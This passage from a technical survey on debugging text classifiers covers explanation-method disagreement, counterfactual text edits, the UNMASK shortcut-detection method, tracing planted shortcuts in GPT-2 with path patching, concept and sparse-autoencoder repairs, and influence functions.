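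For a given model, the explanation methods usually had better faithfulness scores for the same gender, so the model seems to determine which gender has the better scores. The gaps between genders persisted in two models that the researchers trained from scratch on balanced data, so they conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the gaps.

When gender is the label, the gap could also come from how the classifier works. Suppose it detects female words and predicts "male" when there are none. Removing "she" changes the prediction but removing "he" does not, so no explanation of a male sentence could get a high comprehensiveness score. Balanced training data wouldn't prevent this gap.

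Toxicity classifiers may well treat "not toxic" as a default in this way. If so, comprehensiveness would be low for missed toxic comments with any explanation method. It therefore makes sense to measure faithfulness separately for false positives and false negatives, and to compare methods only within each group.

### What disagreement means

When two methods explain the same prediction differently, one of them may be wrong, they may measure different things, or the prediction may be uncertain. Different checks can help distinguish these causes.

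#### Error

The simplest sign of error is that a method gives different results when it is rerun on the same model and input. If LIME's top words change with the random seed, the difference between its results and another method's may be sampling noise. Something is also wrong with the method or its settings if the scores don't add up to their known total, or if a planted token ranks near the bottom of the list.

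Artificial texts can reveal a method's bias towards certain tokens or positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six methods on BERT-type classifiers and records how often each method's top token is a comma or stands at a particular position. Some of the tests use sequences that contain only periods and commas. If one method favours a position and another doesn't on the same classifier, the preference is at least partly due to the method.

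Two explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a fault, such as a bad way of hiding words. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree during training. This could spare users from conflicting explanations, but higher agreement would not by itself make the explanations more faithful.

#### A difference of question

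*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods is informative only when they use the same baseline, path, perturbations and way of valuing partial inputs. Plain gradients and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, so disagreement between them is expected. In the "not bad" example, occlusion and Shapley values were both correct even though they gave "bad" opposite signs.

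A developer can test for this by matching the settings, starting with the output (the same label, as a logit or a probability) and the units (tokens, words or phrases). If the conflict disappears, the difference in settings caused it.

Occlusion and Shapley values can be compared exactly on a short text. If a comment is divided into ten phrases, the 1,024 model runs needed for exact Shapley values include the 11 that occlusion needs. Because both methods use the same outputs and neither involves sampling, any difference between their scores must come from what they measure.

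This reading probably explains much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found, because the six methods they compared compute different things. It can't explain why LIME gives different answers on repeated runs, or why Input × Gradient often ranked a planted token last.

#### An uncertain prediction

There is little evidence that disagreement between explanations signals an unreliable prediction. The agreement figures in the DeBERTa-v3 study of medical abstracts came from one correctly classified abstract per class. Firmawan and Darnoto examined 150 misclassified texts per task and report that many had less concentrated SHAP scores, but they give no figures for correct predictions. Thackshanaramana suggests that models' explanations conflict most near the decision boundary, where a small change would alter the prediction, but bases this on aggregate patterns.

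Explanation methods probably don't disagree on every prediction the classifier is unsure about. They may well disagree when a text contains only weak evidence, because all its scores are close to zero and small errors can reorder them. But a classifier can also be unsure because strong evidence on both sides nearly cancels out, say +5 from one word and −4.8 from another, and methods could easily agree on those two words.

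Methods can also disagree about confident predictions. In "You idiot, you moron", occlusion can score both insults near zero, while Shapley values divide the credit between them. The methods disagree because the two insults are duplicate evidence, which also makes the prediction more secure.

A convincing test would check whether disagreement between explanations predicts errors better than the classifier's confidence does, on texts of similar length with the same predicted label. Confidence comes with every prediction, while measuring disagreement takes at least two explanations, so disagreement would have to improve on confidence to justify the extra computation.

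## How can a suspected cause be tested by editing the text?

A high attribution doesn't prove that a word caused a prediction, but it gives the developer a hypothesis to test. If "gg" ranks first for "Lovely evening everyone, gg", the developer can change it to "bye" and run the classifier again. The comment still means the same, so its toxicity score should hardly move. The effect of the edit is

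Δp = p(edited text) − p(original text)

where p is the probability of the label that the suspected feature seems to support. If the probability of "toxic" falls from 0.74 to 0.12, Δp is −0.62. Researchers call this a counterfactual edit. Unlike occlusion, it leaves a natural sentence, and it can also test features that aren't single words, such as length.

The new word may have an effect of its own, so one edit isn't enough. For example, "bye" might lower the toxicity score of any comment. The developer can try several replacements, edit many comments in the same way, and add "gg" to comments that don't contain it.

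Words that carry meaning are harder to test. Replacing "biopsy" with "tissue sample" keeps the meaning of a medical abstract, so even if the prediction stays the same, the classifier may still give too much weight to the procedure under either name.

Editing the text can show that even a very plausible cause doesn't explain every error. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) examined a system that answers questions about a passage. In 192 of its errors, it had picked a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong person's name, which suggested that the wrong answer had distracted it. When they replaced the wrong answer with a meaningless symbol, the system found the right one in only 48% of cases. In 23% it still chose the same spot in the text, including the symbol, so something else had caused those errors. In the remaining 29% it chose a different wrong answer, usually another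 distractor.

### Edits that aim to flip the label

Many tools search for the smallest edit that changes the label the classifier assigns, even if it also changes the text's meaning. Formally, they minimise the distance d(x, x′) between the original text x and the edited text x′, subject to f(x′) = y′, where f is the classifier and y′ is the new label.

Such a flip is often no sign of a fault. If "I loved the movie" becomes "I hated the movie", the prediction should change. For a text that the classifier originally got right, the meaning of the result depends on whether the edit changed the correct label:

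| | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label stays the same | The classifier relied on something irrelevant | The edited feature wasn't decisive |
| Correct label changes | The classifier probably responded correctly | The classifier missed a relevant change |

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that can produce all four cases. The generator is the language model GPT-2, trained on pairs of similar sentences to write variations on a text. The user can choose the type of change, such as a negation or a deletion, and where it goes. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice writes its edits without using the classifier. They become an explanation only when someone selects the ones that change the prediction.

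These edits can reveal behaviour that attributions miss. In one example, a classifier was 98.2% confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" a low score, yet changing it to "woman" in one question flipped the prediction. SHAP gave "in depression" a high score, but changing it to "suicidal" made no difference. A developer who read only the scores would have expected the wrong results from these edits. The scores weren't necessarily wrong, though, since SHAP hides words instead of replacing them.

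*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) proposes FIZLE, which prompts a large language model to flip the label with minimal changes to the text. A guided version first asks the language model which words caused the prediction, then has it edit only some of those words. The language model has no access to the classifier's internals, so its choice of words is a guess about what ought to matter. The prompt also says that the classifier was right, so a developer would have to rewrite the prompt to study errors.

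*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared both tools with two that use the classifier's gradients. HotFlip uses the gradients to choose replacement tokens, even if the resulting text is odd. CLOSS first uses a language model to generate plausible words, then chooses among them using gradients and Shapley values. The classifiers were BERT models for film-review sentiment (SST-2) and for deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), with 1,000 texts for each task. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to GPT-2, so lower values suggest more natural writing.

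| Method | SST-2: flipped | Similarity to original | Perplexity | QNLI: flipped | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, direct | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

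CLOSS flipped the most labels on both tasks, while the language models wrote more natural text. Polyjuice isn't designed to flip labels, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. FIZLE used GPT-4 Turbo, and newer language models may do better. *iFlip* (2026) describes a generator that refines its edits over several rounds of feedback.

When testing a suspected cause, knowing whether an edit changed the correct label matters more than a high flip rate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked language models to make texts harder to classify without changing the correct label. On a task that compares two sentences, a classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 57% on GPT-3.5's versions but only to 81% on GPT-4o's. Nobody checked whether the correct labels had stayed the same. The weaker model may have written harder texts, but it seems more likely that it accidentally changed the correct label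 more often.

### Correlation in the data and use by the model

Suspected causes can also be found in the training data. Entailment models perform natural language inference (NLI), which means labeling a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In several NLI datasets, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis does better than chance, even though the label is supposed to describe how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The hypotheses must therefore contain clues to the label, such as negation words, which are more common in contradictions.

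But a model that sees both sentences may not rely on those clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and edited the other sentence so that the correct label changed. A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences could predict the new label, despite the strong clues in the hypothesis. A larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models sometimes rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

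RoBERTa does seem to use negation as a clue. Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice to negate the hypotheses of 895 pairs that a RoBERTa model had correctly labelled neutral. Adding "not" or "n't" changed about 43% of the predictions to contradiction, and replacing a word such as "a" or "the" with "no" changed 92.8%. Some of these changes may have been correct, because a negated hypothesis can contradict the premise, but others were clear mistakes. For a premise about a woman holding a baby by a window, the model labelled "This woman isn't looking out the window" a contradiction, but labelled the same sentence with "is not" neutral.

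### UNMASK

Wu and colleagues knew to look for negation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes a way to find such patterns automatically and then test whether a classifier uses them. One pattern it found in MNLI, a large NLI dataset, was negation in the hypothesis.

To start the search, GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposes up to five surface patterns and writes each one as a rule, a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The negation rule, for example, returns true if the hypothesis contains one of 21 words, such as "not", "never" or "isn't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the rules match their descriptions, and software merges duplicates. These two steps reduce the 625 candidates to 172.

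The method then uses statistical tests to keep the rules associated with a particular label. The main measure is the odds ratio, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, 53% are contradictions, so the odds are 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. Of the other pairs, about 28% are contradictions, so the odds are about 0.40. The odds ratio is 1.13/0.40, or roughly 2.8 (the paper's exact figure is 2.86). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. A rule must reach 1.5 and be statistically significant in one part of the data and in another part held back for checking. From the rules that pass, the method selects the ten that score best on a mixture of odds ratio, how common the pattern is and how well it predicts the label, and the negation rule ranked eighth.

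The next step is a quick check of whether the classifier predicts contradiction more often when a negation word is present, among pairs that aren't contradictions. Both BERT and RoBERTa did, so the rule went on to the editing stage.

GPT-4o then rewrites pairs that contain the pattern, with instructions to remove it, keep the correct label and not just swap in synonyms. The rule is applied again to check that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label, and failed attempts go back to GPT-4o with feedback. For negation, this produced usable edits of 421 different pairs, and the probability of contradiction fell by 7.9 points on average. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the average fall exceeds 3 points and is statistically significant at the 1% level, so both models count as using negation.

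#### Which patterns the models used

The tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model. These four show the range of results (the average changes appear to be BERT's):

| Pattern | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Pairs edited | Average change, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
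| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

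The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is right in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because the average fall was almost as large as for negation and the test had only 27 pairs. By the paper's estimate, a test that small would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time. RoBERTa's result for the third pattern in the table is better evidence, because its average change was close to zero over 78 pairs.

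#### What else the edits changed

An edit often removes several patterns at once. One hypothesis about temples in Nepal contained "neither", "nor" and "no one", and its premise used "all" twice. A single rewrite removed four of the ten patterns, so the change in probability can't show which of them mattered. The paper therefore treats each figure as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

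The same rewrite shows how narrow a rule can be. The new hypothesis uses "cannot", which isn't among the rule's 21 negation words, so the rule counts the negation as removed. As written, the rule also matches only lowercase words, so it misses "No" at the start of a sentence, the form of negation that had the strongest effect in the Polyjuice experiment.

Edits can also change the correct label by accident. A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and found that the label was unchanged for 49 of 50 comments from a toxicity dataset, but for only 45 of 50 NLI pairs. The failed NLI pairs had drifted from entailment or contradiction towards neutral. This drift can be mistaken for the effect of a shortcut. If a tenth of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, and a sound classifier lowered its probability of contradiction by 80 points on those, the average would fall by 8 points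 without any shortcut. The true distortion is probably smaller, since the reviewer counted borderline cases as failures, but average changes of 7 or 8 points still call for caution.

*RATE* (2024), which studies models that score the quality of answers, rewrites each text twice, once to change a feature and once to change it back. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels out much of the effect of rewriting itself. A developer could use the same control when testing a text classifier.

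#### Sentiment and toxicity

On two film-review datasets, the method confirmed none of the patterns it tested. It selected ten patterns for each dataset, with average odds ratios of about 5, and had enough examples to test 13 of the 20. The average changes were under 1 point. All the patterns were lists of sentiment words such as "terrible" or "superb", which are legitimate evidence. BERT may still use these words, because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment and the classifier could therefore rely on the rest of the text. It may also use shortcuts that weren't tested, such as numerical ratings like "4/10", which Ebert and colleagues found a film-review classifier using.

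For toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava used CivilComments, a large set of online comments, and their tests confirmed all ten patterns on both models. Six were lists containing words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points on BERT. The largest fall, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are as relevant to toxicity as "terrible" is to sentiment, so a confirmed pattern isn't always a fault, and the developer still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

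A rule can count words or compare lengths, but these tests never cover some shortcuts because topic, tone and writing style are hard to express in a line of code.

### Retraining with the same rules

A confirmed rule can also help repair the classifier, because it can be used to sort the training data automatically. Dividing the examples by whether they contain negation and by their three NLI labels gives six groups. If a developer retrains on equal numbers from each group, negation no longer predicts contradiction.

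Ravuru and Srivastava tried several ways of using these groups. The one that worked best for NLI was a version of "product of experts", which trains the classifier alongside a simple model whose only input is which patterns are present. The simple model already accounts for what the patterns predict, so the classifier gains less by learning them. They tested the trained classifier on HANS, a set of pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, often to say something different. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% (guessing would score 50%), while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by less than 1.2 points.

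After the repair, BERT still failed on most examples where the hypothesis was a continuous piece of the premise but didn't follow from it. Its accuracy on them rose only from 1% to 19%. The search for patterns also accounts for only part of the overall improvement. With the standard version of product of experts, UNMASK's patterns brought HANS accuracy to 63.8%, but a list of the single words most associated with each label brought it to 60.5% in one run.

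For CivilComments, the researchers divided the test comments into 16 groups, toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities, and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly but only 59.0% in its worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians. Retraining just the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reported a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%.

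The editing stage contributed little to this improvement and is more useful for diagnosis. Nine of the ten toxicity patterns also passed a stricter test on BERT, in which each edit removed one pattern and kept the others. Leaving out the tenth raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

Before retraining, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, higher than BERT, and retraining added only 4.1 points. But its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments started below BERT's, at 55.7%, and retraining raised it to 72.1%. A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore can't assume that the old shortcuts are gone. The same edited texts can be used to check any classifier, and finding the NLI patterns and writing all the edits cost less than $10 in language-model fees.

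## Can a fault be traced to part of the model or to training examples?

Editing a text can confirm that "gg" pushes a classifier towards "toxic", but it doesn't show where in the network this happens or which training comments caused it. A developer with access to the model's internals can look for the attention heads or activations responsible, and one who also has the training data can look for the comments.

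### Planted actor names in GPT-2

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* traces a planted shortcut through GPT-2, a small language model. The study cut film reviews down to two sentences and changed the actors' names in a few of them, putting one actor, such as Morgan Freeman, into positive reviews and another, such as Adam Sandler, into negative ones. The names appeared in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3% (the paper gives 0.03% in one place, which doesn't match this count). GPT-2 then learned to answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

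These are the accuracies on test reviews, averaged over four models with different actors:

| Test reviews | Actor planted in positive reviews | Original actor | Actor planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained names, the models misclassified almost every review with a contradicting name.

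#### Logit attribution

Each attention head adds a vector to a running total, and so does the small feed-forward network in each layer. The final logits depend on that total. Logit attribution estimates how much one component's vector z adds to one label's logit compared with the other's:

LD(z) = z · (w_A − w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the learned weights that produce the logits for "A" and "B". If a head adds 1.5 to the logit for "A" and 0.2 to the logit for "B", its score is 1.3. Computing the score takes one forward pass, but it covers only direct effects, so a component that matters because it changes what later heads do could score zero.

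#### Path patching

Path patching tests which components carry the effect of the name, including indirectly:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name and record the difference between the two logits.
2. Replace the name with a neutral one of the same gender and number of tokens, run the model again and store each component's output.
3. Run the original review once more, but swap one component's output for the stored one. Let the swap affect only a chosen destination, such as the final output.
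4. Repeat this for every component and see which swaps change the logit difference most.

A second round can use the heads found in the first round as the destination, which shows where they get their information.

The researchers did this on 200 positive reviews that contained the actor from negative reviews. Head 11.2, in the last layer (layers are numbered from zero), had the largest effect. Heads 10.10 and 10.6 had smaller effects, and no feed-forward network had much direct effect. The second round showed that these heads depend mainly on the feed-forward network in the first layer. The likely mechanism is that this network adds information about the actor at the name's position, and the late heads then move it to the final position as evidence for a label.

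To check this, the researchers ran reviews with a neutral name and replaced only the activations along this path with those from the run with the planted name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, whereas the planted name itself lowered it to 63.5%. The path reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so other parts of the network must carry much of the effect.

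Rare shortcuts were harder to locate. As the planted names became rarer in training, more components took part, and the most important head responded similarly to planted and random names.

#### Head-based Token Attribution

The researchers turned these findings into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads with a large logit difference, then scores each token i by what those heads take from it:

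HTA(i) = Σ Aᵢ × LD(xᵢW)

The sum runs over the selected heads. Aᵢ is the attention weight from the final position to token i, xᵢ is the vector at that token, and W is the matrix that turns this vector into what the head passes on. With the weights and effects from the earlier "sick" and "goal" example, HTA gives the same scores as Attention × Gradient, 1.4 and −0.3. But it needs no backward pass, because it counts only each head's direct effect on the logits.

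The researchers compared HTA with LIME and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, testing each review once with the planted name and once with a neutral one. A good method should give planted names larger scores. HTA and LIME did about equally well on AUROC, the probability that a planted name outscores a neutral one, and Integrated Gradients did worse. HTA did better than both on Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation. AUROC stops rising once the two sets of scores barely overlap, whereas Cohen's d keeps growing as the gap widens. A wide gap helps a developer who has to choose a cutoff without knowing which names were planted. HTA also needed much less computation, with one forward pass against LIME's 3,000 (or 1,000, according to the paper's appendix).

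The comparison somewhat favours HTA, because the researchers designed it after seeing how these models process planted names. But HTA also picked up other features. In one ordinary negative review, its top token was the end of "Tarantino", which may be a shortcut that nobody planted.

HTA can mislead when a classifier processes a sentence correctly. GPT-2 may combine information from the whole sentence at the full stop, and HTA would then highlight the full stop.

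#### Switching off the heads

Switching off the late heads in one model cut the accuracy loss caused by contradictory names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. Nearly all the remaining loss came from negative reviews that had been given the name of the actor from positive reviews. Accuracy on these was still 11 points lower than with the original names.

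This repair is attractive because it requires no retraining, but the study covers only one type of shortcut in one small model. Tracing is also easier in GPT-2 than it would be in BERT, because each token in GPT-2 can receive information only from earlier tokens. Later heads can sometimes compensate for those a developer switches off. In a medical classifier, the heads that respond to "biopsy" probably handle legitimate evidence too, so switching them off could reduce accuracy more than it did in this study.

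### Concepts instead of words

A concept explanation describes a prediction in terms of patterns in the activations. Each concept is a direction in activation space, and a text contains the concept to the extent that its activation vector points that way. For the football comment, one concept might be present in "sick goal", "filthy finish" and "disgusting skill". A developer could see that the classifier treats sporting praise as abuse, which would be hard to see from separate scores for "sick" and "filthy".

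The Interpreto library by Poché and colleagues finds concepts in four steps:

1. Split the classifier at a chosen layer and collect the activations there for many texts.
2. Look for recurring directions, for example by clustering the activations.
3. Name each direction from the words or texts that activate it most, or ask a language model for a label.
4. Estimate how much each concept affects the output, for example from gradients.

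Small runs take minutes on an ordinary graphics card. In the imagined case of the emotion classifier with mismatched label numbers, the developer gets a clue from the concepts, which show that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated. This case illustrates how concepts might help but isn't evidence that they do.

Naming the concepts is a weak point. When a language model labelled ten concepts from news texts, its labels included the overlapping "Entity Names", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". If a concept makes no sense, the classifier, the directions or the naming could be at fault, and Poché and colleagues know of no way to tell which.

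#### Ranking concepts by the errors they accompany

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) trained one on a BERT classifier that sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder had 6,144 features, only eight of which could be active for any token.

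SAEfarer makes a confusion matrix for each of the 6,144 features from the texts that activate it, so developers don't have to read through every feature. A developer who wants to know why technology stories are classified as business can rank the features by how often that error occurs among the texts that activate them. This groups errors by subject even when the texts share no words.

The ranking shows only correlation, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature near the top may have no effect on the label. It also ignores how strongly a feature is active. One feature responded most strongly to "space shuttle" and weakly to "shuttled" in an unrelated story, but the ranking counts both texts equally. In a pilot with five PhD students, some found features with high error rates where the confusion seemed reasonable. The tool displayed only snippets, so they couldn't tell whether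 the classifier or the reference label was wrong.

#### Influence and readability

A concept is most useful for debugging if it affects the label and a person can understand it. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, measured both on seven classifiers and four datasets. They removed each concept and recorded how often the label changed among the texts that had activated it. As a substitute for human judgment, they measured how similar in meaning those texts were. Here are the averages for the smallest and largest classifiers:

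| Method | BERT: labels changed | BERT: similarity | Llama 8B: labels changed | Llama 8B: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |

HI-Concept looks for concepts that change the output. Le Bail and colleagues propose ClassifSAE, which trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that imitates the original model's labels. HI-Concept's concepts changed more labels on six of the seven classifiers, but the texts associated with ClassifSAE's concepts were more similar to each other on all seven.

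Similarity may be the wrong goal when a shortcut causes the fault. Comments signed "gg" could be about anything, so a concept that responded only to "gg" would score poorly on similarity even though it was what the developer needed to find.

#### Removing concepts to repair a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a repair method, SHIFT, in which a person reads the features that affect a classifier and removes the irrelevant ones. The researchers tested it on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession.

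Their classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT found 67 features that affected its predictions, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They set these to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
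|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Unlike retraining on balanced groups, SHIFT needs no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers abandoned a version that used single neurons because they could interpret almost none of those neurons. They had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves, so the result doesn't show that someone who didn't suspect gender would have removed the same features.

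Removing features was less effective on a larger model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the task on Gemma-2-2B, which is roughly 30 times larger. SHIFT alone brought accuracy in the worst group to only 43.7%. Retraining the final classifier on the remaining features raised it to 92.4%.

Yin and colleagues also propose a faster search, CircuitLasso. It predicts the label from the features with a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and a person then looks for gender-related features among those with the largest coefficients. The search took 47 seconds on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 371 for SHIFT, and the repaired classifiers were about equally accurate. These times exclude the hours a person may spend reading features. A simpler method, which trains a classifier on a small selection of features,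 reached 87.5% accuracy in the worst group, so it makes sense to try that first.

### Tracing an error to training examples

When bad labels make a classifier flag "You absolute legend, thank you!", neither word scores nor concepts can reveal the cause. Retraining without a training example directly tests whether that example caused the error, but this takes a separate training run for each example.

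Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. In words, the influence of a training example on a prediction is

(gradient for the new text) · (inverse curvature) · (gradient for the training example)

Both gradients describe how the loss changes with the model's parameters, not with the words. For the new text, the loss is low when the model is confident in the label it predicted. The curvature is a matrix that measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set bends as the parameters change. Where the other examples strongly constrain a parameter, the curvature is high and its inverse is small, so one example can hardly shift that parameter.

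The product is positive if training on the example also makes the model more confident about the new text. Training on a comment such as "what a legend", wrongly labelled toxic, would raise the toxicity score of other comments with "legend", so the example should have a positive influence. Removing it from the training set should lower the model's confidence that the thank-you comment is toxic.

#### Do influence functions work on transformers?

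The mathematics assumes that training has fully converged and that the loss has a single minimum, but neither is true of a typical transformer. The curvature matrix is also too big to compute, so software must approximate its effect. For BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, the matrix would have about 12 quadrillion entries.

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested the approximation on BERT. They trained only the last four layers, on 10,000 examples, and explaining one text still took about ten minutes. They then removed a tenth of the training examples, retrained, and measured the change in the model's confidence, in percentage points:

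| Examples removed | Film-review sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive influence | −6.0 | −11.6 |
| Most negative influence | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Influence near zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random | −1.7 | +0.1 |

This is good evidence that the scores identify helpful groups of examples. It doesn't show that the single top-ranked example had much effect, since each removal covered 1,000 examples.

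Influential training examples were most informative on sentence pairs. BERT correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". But the most influential training pairs didn't involve active and passive verbs. Instead, the two sentences in each pair shared many words, like "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price". This suggests that the model had reached the right answer by counting shared words. Scores for single words couldn't easily show that, because word overlap is a relation between the two sentences.

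Han and colleagues also tested this suspicion by fitting a curve to the training pairs' word overlap and influence. The link between high overlap and strong influence, in either direction, was about five times as strong for test pairs built around overlap as for ordinary ones. They caution that a pattern among influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used that pattern.

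#### Which words in the training examples mattered?

A developer given a list of influential examples must still work out what the examples have in common. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore scores the words inside them, for example by taking the gradient of an example's influence with respect to its words. If a classifier flags "yo! that's sick", this method could highlight the exclamation mark in the training comment "shut up!".

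They tested several combinations on BERT. In the first test, they used 100 film reviews that contained a numerical rating and counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words. In the second, they used sentence pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment, probably because the sentences shared words. They counted how often the top word in an influential training pair appeared in both sentences.

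| How they chose training examples | How they scored words | Rating found | Shared word found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | All words equally | 0% | 32% |
| Influence | Gradient | 98% | 38% |
| Influence | Integrated Gradients | 78% | 40% |
| Similarity | Gradient | 84% | 72% |
| Similarity | Integrated Gradients | 53% | 81% |

Ordinary word attribution on the reviews themselves found the rating 64% of the time with gradients and 78% with Integrated Gradients. The combination can therefore help a lot, but no version was best on both tests, so a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

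On tweets, the method suggested that a hate-speech classifier relied on "@", "!", "you", "white" and "trash". Masking "!" changed 7.6% of the predictions and masking "white" changed 33.3%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. The punctuation looks like a shortcut, but "white" and "trash" are less clear, since they may come from the insult "white trash".

Influential examples also revealed a fault in how a model answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. For questions like "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training questions had the same form but different subjects. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then changed "the same as" to "different from", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed.

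In a user study, nine graduate students looked for planted words that had caused film reviews to get the wrong label. They found 47% of these words with the combined method, 32% with Integrated Gradients and 4% with influential examples alone. Nine people are too few to establish a difference between the combined method and Integrated Gradients, but whole training examples were clearly of little use without highlighting.

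Tracing a fault in these ways requires texts that show it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this requirement the biggest caveat to their approach, since every review in the rating test contained a rating.

#### How far to trust influence scores

*Under the Influence* (2026) questions whether the effect of removing one example is the right thing to estimate, because it depends heavily on chance in retraining and can miss the effects of groups. If 300 training comments containing "legend" are wrongly labeled toxic, removing one changes almost nothing because the other 299 remain. Occlusion has the same weakness with "You idiot, you moron", where removing one insult may barely change the score because the other remains.

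Influence scores may also predict the effect of a repair poorly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several studies of large language models found only a weak match between estimated influence and the actual effect of removing or reweighting examples. A fine-tuned classifier is a simpler case, but a developer should still retrain before concluding that the top-ranked examples caused an error.

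A developer can use less compute by looking up the training texts whose final vectors are closest to that of the misclassified text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier finding that simple similarity measures like this match influence functions on text classification. Computing the vectors takes only one forward pass per training text, and the developer can store them and reuse them for every later error.

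The neighbours can also help distinguish bad labels from missing data. If the closest texts to the thank-you comment are other compliments labelled toxic, the labels need correcting. If the closest texts to "go unalive yourself" are unrelated to self-harm, the training data probably lacks relevant examples.

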